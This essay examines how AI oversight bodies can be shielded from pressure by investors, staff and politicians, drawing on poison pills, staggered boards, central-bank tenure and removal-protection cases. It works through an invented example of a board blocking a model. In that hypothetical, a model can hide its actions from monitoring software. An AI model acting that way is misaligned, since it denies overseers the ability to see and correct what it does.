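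A poison pill works against an investor who buys shares to gain control. If anyone acquires more than a set percentage without the board's approval, every other shareholder gets the right to buy new shares at a discount. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $50 each, and its pill takes effect at 15 per cent. An investor buys 15 million shares, so the holders of the other 85 million may buy one new share at $25 for each share they own. If they all do, the company has 185 million shares worth about $38.50 each. The investor's stake falls from 15 per cent to about 8 per cent and loses about $172 million, which goes to the other shareholders. Investors know this in advance, so they almost never cross the limit.

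A pill doesn't stop a proxy fight, because an activist can ask for votes without buying more shares. But a pill and a staggered board are much stronger together. The pill prevents an investor from buying control, and the staggered board means the investor must win two elections to get a majority that could cancel the pill.

Economists disagree about whether staggered boards harm companies. In *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005), Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found that US companies with staggered boards were worth less, relative to their assets, than similar companies without them. They argued that directors who are hard to replace can do a worse job without being removed. But companies already doing badly may adopt staggered boards to protect themselves, so the lower value might be a cause of staggered boards rather than an effect.

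Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe (2017), in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, tried to solve this problem by comparing the same companies before and after they changed their boards. They found no evidence that adopting a staggered board reduced value. It seemed to help companies that did a lot of research or depended on long relationships with customers and suppliers, perhaps because such companies need a board that can keep a promise for several years. But companies also choose when to change their boards, so this comparison doesn't fully avoid the problem.

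A court case in 2010 came closer to an experiment. A Delaware judge allowed shareholders of the gas supplier Airgas to bring forward an annual meeting, a ruling that would have weakened staggered boards generally. The state's supreme court reversed it weeks later. Cohen and Charles Wang found that the shares of companies with staggered boards rose after the first decision and fell after the second, as they would if investors thought these boards harmful. Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov later reported that the result disappeared when they excluded a few very small companies. The average effect of staggered boards is probably modest, and they may help some companies and harm others.

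The argument for research companies could apply to AI developers, whose safety work may take years to show results. However, these studies all measure value to shareholders, so a safety decision that lost investors money but protected everyone else would count as a failure.

Adopting a poison pill harms directors' own careers. Johnson, Karpoff and Wittry (2024), in *The Consequences to Directors for Deploying Poison Pills*, tracked outside directors at US companies from 2003 to 2020. They compared directors whose board had adopted a pill with colleagues on their other boards who had no connection to one. In an average year, a director had a 10.8 per cent chance of leaving a board. Adopting a pill raised that chance by 2 to 4 percentage points and lowered the 18.7 per cent chance of joining a new board by 1.4 to 4 points. Support in shareholder votes fell by less than 2 points. These effects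 were at least as large when no takeover or activist threatened the company, so such threats don't seem to explain them.

Investors also seem to value these directors less. A company's shares usually fall slightly when one of its directors dies, but they rose on average when the director had been involved with a poison pill. The two average reactions differed by 2.6 percentage points.

Directors suffered mainly when their poison pill lasted longer than a year or shareholders hadn't voted on it. The study leaves out companies with dual-class shares, so it doesn't cover Alphabet or Meta. But it gives the boards of other listed companies a reason to seek protection in advance, for a limited time and with the consent of the shareholders it will restrain. If a board adopts a pill during a dispute over a safety decision, it may keep control of the company, but its members may lose standing elsewhere.

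### What each protection leaves exposed

Central banks, federal agencies and companies use different rules, but every rule blocks some kinds of pressure and leaves others.

| Protection | What it makes harder | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Replacing members soon after an unwelcome decision | Hopes of reappointment or a later job; pressure to resign early |
| Dismissal only for cause | Dismissing members for their judgements | Accusations of misconduct, legal bills and public attacks |
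| Secure funding | Punishing a finding through the budget | Refusing access to models and records |
| Duty to publish | Burying a finding | Pressure over wording and over what to test |
| Decision rules set in advance | Bargaining over a single case | Pressure on whoever writes the rule, runs the test or grants exceptions |

Fixed terms protect overseers best when they are long and end at different times. The Fed's seven governors have 14-year terms, and one ends every two years. A president who only fills seats as terms expire can choose two governors in four years and needs eight years to choose a majority, though many governors leave early, which lets presidents fill seats faster. Short terms give much less protection. Anthropic's trustees need their colleagues' votes every year to stay on, so they have some protection from outsiders but little from the other trustees.

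How well a rule allowing dismissal only for cause protects members depends on who judges the cause. Cook's case would look very different if the president's own advisers weren't conducting the hearing. The rule also covers only members, so an opponent who can't remove them can still target the staff who run the tests.

An AI evaluator's funding is easier to protect than its access to information. Congress doesn't control the Federal Reserve's budget, and pooled funding could give evaluators similar independence. But a central bank can set interest rates without commercial banks' approval, while an evaluator depends on the developer for models to test. Secure funding is most useful when evaluators also have a legal right to access those models.

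If an oversight body has a duty to publish a report by a set date, an official can't stop the report simply by doing nothing. Someone would have to break a rule, and journalists could ask for the report on the due date. A superior may still press the body to test something less embarrassing next time, and a publication deadline wouldn't reveal that the other test was never run.

A board loses more by retreating if it has set its rules in advance. It might announce that it will hold back any model that fails a particular test, before anyone knows which model will fail. In the earlier example, *G*, the expected damage from giving way, was 40 points, 10 of them from lost credibility. If the board would also break its own published rule by retreating, that loss might double to 20 points and *G* would rise to 50. None of the four campaigns in the example raised *H*, the expected damage from holding,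 above 45, so the board could now withstand any one of them. It would still give way to the staff and government campaigns together, which raise *H* to 65.

Protection from one source of pressure can also increase the influence of another. The Supreme Court described federal commissions as insulated from the president but "not from politics", because Congress gains influence over them. Similarly, if investors can't remove a company's safety committee, its members may depend more on the chief executive, who still controls what they see.

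### The case against protecting overseers

The case for protecting overseers depends on their deserving to win, but the people who press them may know more than they do. A developer's engineers work with a model every day, while the directors of a safety committee may see only a few slides about it each month. Google's staff had no seat on the company's boards when they objected to Project Maven, and a petition was their best way to be heard. Rules that protect members from threats can also let them ignore informed objections.

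Rules against removal protect bad overseers as well as good ones. Suppose a developer persuades a friendly government to appoint three former colleagues to an AI commission for ten years. A later government that wants stricter oversight can't remove them, so protections meant to limit the industry's influence now preserve it. This is called capture, and it can happen without bribery. Members who talk mostly to developers and hope to work for them one day can come to see every problem from the developers' side.

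Even a competent and honest body can lack legitimacy. An overseer that holds back a model may delay a medical discovery or cause job losses in a region, and the people affected never chose its members. The Supreme Court argued in the Slaughter case that voters can control the government only if they know whom to blame "and whom to fire". The Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns for limits on government, makes the same complaint in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, saying that officials protected from removal had "no meaningful check on their power". The objection is stronger against a private trust whose members choose their own successors, because voters can at least replace a president who appoints bad commissioners.

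Elections are a blunt way to judge a commissioner, though, because voters choose a president for many reasons and can hardly express a view on one AI safety decision. Whoever can dismiss an overseer may also have a stake in the case, as a president does when an institute criticises a company the president favours. According to the Congressional Research Service, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in the Cook case that the public gains nothing if a president can "intimidate members of the Federal Reserve into doing his bidding". These points rebut the argument for dismissal at will, but not the argument that there must be some way to remove a body that keeps getting things wrong.

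Defenders of protected bodies usually offer three safeguards. The body must publish its reasons, someone else can hear appeals, and overseers can be removed, but only slowly. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on how they would work in a real dispute.

### A worked case: blocking a model

Suppose a law lets a five-member board hold back a dangerous AI model for up to 26 weeks. The board's testers find that a new model can hide its actions from monitoring software, and the board blocks it. The developer says the testers made a mistake. Hundreds of its employees sign a letter, its largest investors complain about lost sales, and several senators call for the board's dismissal.

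Nobody knows yet who is right. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous. All the numbers here are invented. Releasing a dangerous model does 100 points of damage, and holding back a safe one costs 2 points a week, or 52 over the full period. If politicians dismiss the board and release the model at once, the expected cost is 100*p*. If the block stands, the expected cost of a mistake is 52(1 − *p*). The two are equal when

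*p* = 52 / 152 ≈ 34 per cent.

The block should therefore stand if there is more than about a one in three chance that the board is right. That threshold depends on the stakes. If the harm could reach 1,000 points, a 5 per cent chance would be enough to justify the block. If the model were urgently needed and each week of delay did 10 points of harm, the chance would have to be 72 per cent. Critics who point to the harm from delay are therefore making a relevant argument, even if they know nothing about the test.

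Now suppose that *p* is 60 per cent, and that an appeal panel can re-examine the evidence and decide after five weeks. The panel is equally likely to decide correctly whether the model is dangerous or safe.

| What happens after the block | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Politicians dismiss the board and release the model at once | 60.0 |
| The block stands for 26 weeks, with no appeal | 20.8 |
| Appeal to a panel that is right 70% of the time | 27.0 |
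| Appeal to a panel that is right 80% of the time | 19.4 |
| Appeal to a panel that is right 90% of the time | 11.7 |

An appeal improves matters only if the panel is right at least 78 per cent of the time. A less accurate panel does more harm by releasing dangerous models than good by releasing safe ones. Campaigners will also turn to the panel once they learn that it has the last word. If pressure led a panel that is normally right 80 per cent of the time to overturn half of all correct blocks, the expected loss would rise to 37.4, well above the loss with no appeal. The panel therefore needs at least as much protection as the board, and it should have its own technical staff.

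Published reasons make the panel more accurate. The board would have to state which test the model failed, how sure it is, and what evidence would change its mind. The developer could then repeat the test with outside witnesses, and an employee who had spotted a mistake would know where to report it. Some details might help criminals, so the panel would see the full reasons and the public would see a shorter version. Published reasons also help outsiders tell whether a complaint is about the evidence or the cost of complying.

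Slow removal also allows a board to be judged on many cases, which matters because a single case is weak evidence of the board's quality. Suppose that a good board's blocks are right 60 per cent of the time, a poor board's 20 per cent, and the panel is right 90 per cent of the time. The panel will overturn 42 per cent of the good board's blocks and 74 per cent of the poor board's. If the law opened removal proceedings once the panel had overturned at least seven of a board's ten blocks, the poor board would face them about 75 per cent of the time and the good board about 7 per cent. If proceedings opened after the first overturned block, a good board would often be punished for an honest mistake.

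During the wait for ten cases, a poor board could hold back several safe models, though the appeal panel limits that damage. Some misconduct needs a faster response. If a member hides a test result or owns shares in a competitor, a hearing should follow within weeks. Neither the politicians who want the member gone nor the member's own colleagues should conduct it.

A government may still insist on making the final decision. In Canada, it can do so on monetary policy without dismissing anyone. Since 1967, the finance minister has been able to overrule the central bank, but only by a written, public order, and no minister is known to have used this power. In the invented case, a minister could order the model's release in the same way. Voters would know whom to blame, and the board would remain in place for the next decision. A popular leader might not mind the blame, so this works best where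 newspapers and opposition parties can make an order embarrassing.

The board should reverse its decision if it learns that it was wrong. If the developer shows in the third week that the testers used the wrong settings, the board should lift the block that day, however unpleasant the campaign has been. Keeping the block to look strong would mean losing 2 points a week for nothing. But if the employees only threaten to resign and don't dispute the test, they have given the board no reason to think the model is safe.

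The threat of a mass resignation could still defeat a board that supervises only one company, as it did at OpenAI in 2023, because the staff could move to a developer outside the board's authority. A board with legal authority over every developer in the country is in a better position, because the engineers' next employer would have to pass the same test. They could escape it only by moving abroad, which fewer of them would do. The board's members could weigh those departures as a real loss without treating them as evidence about the model.
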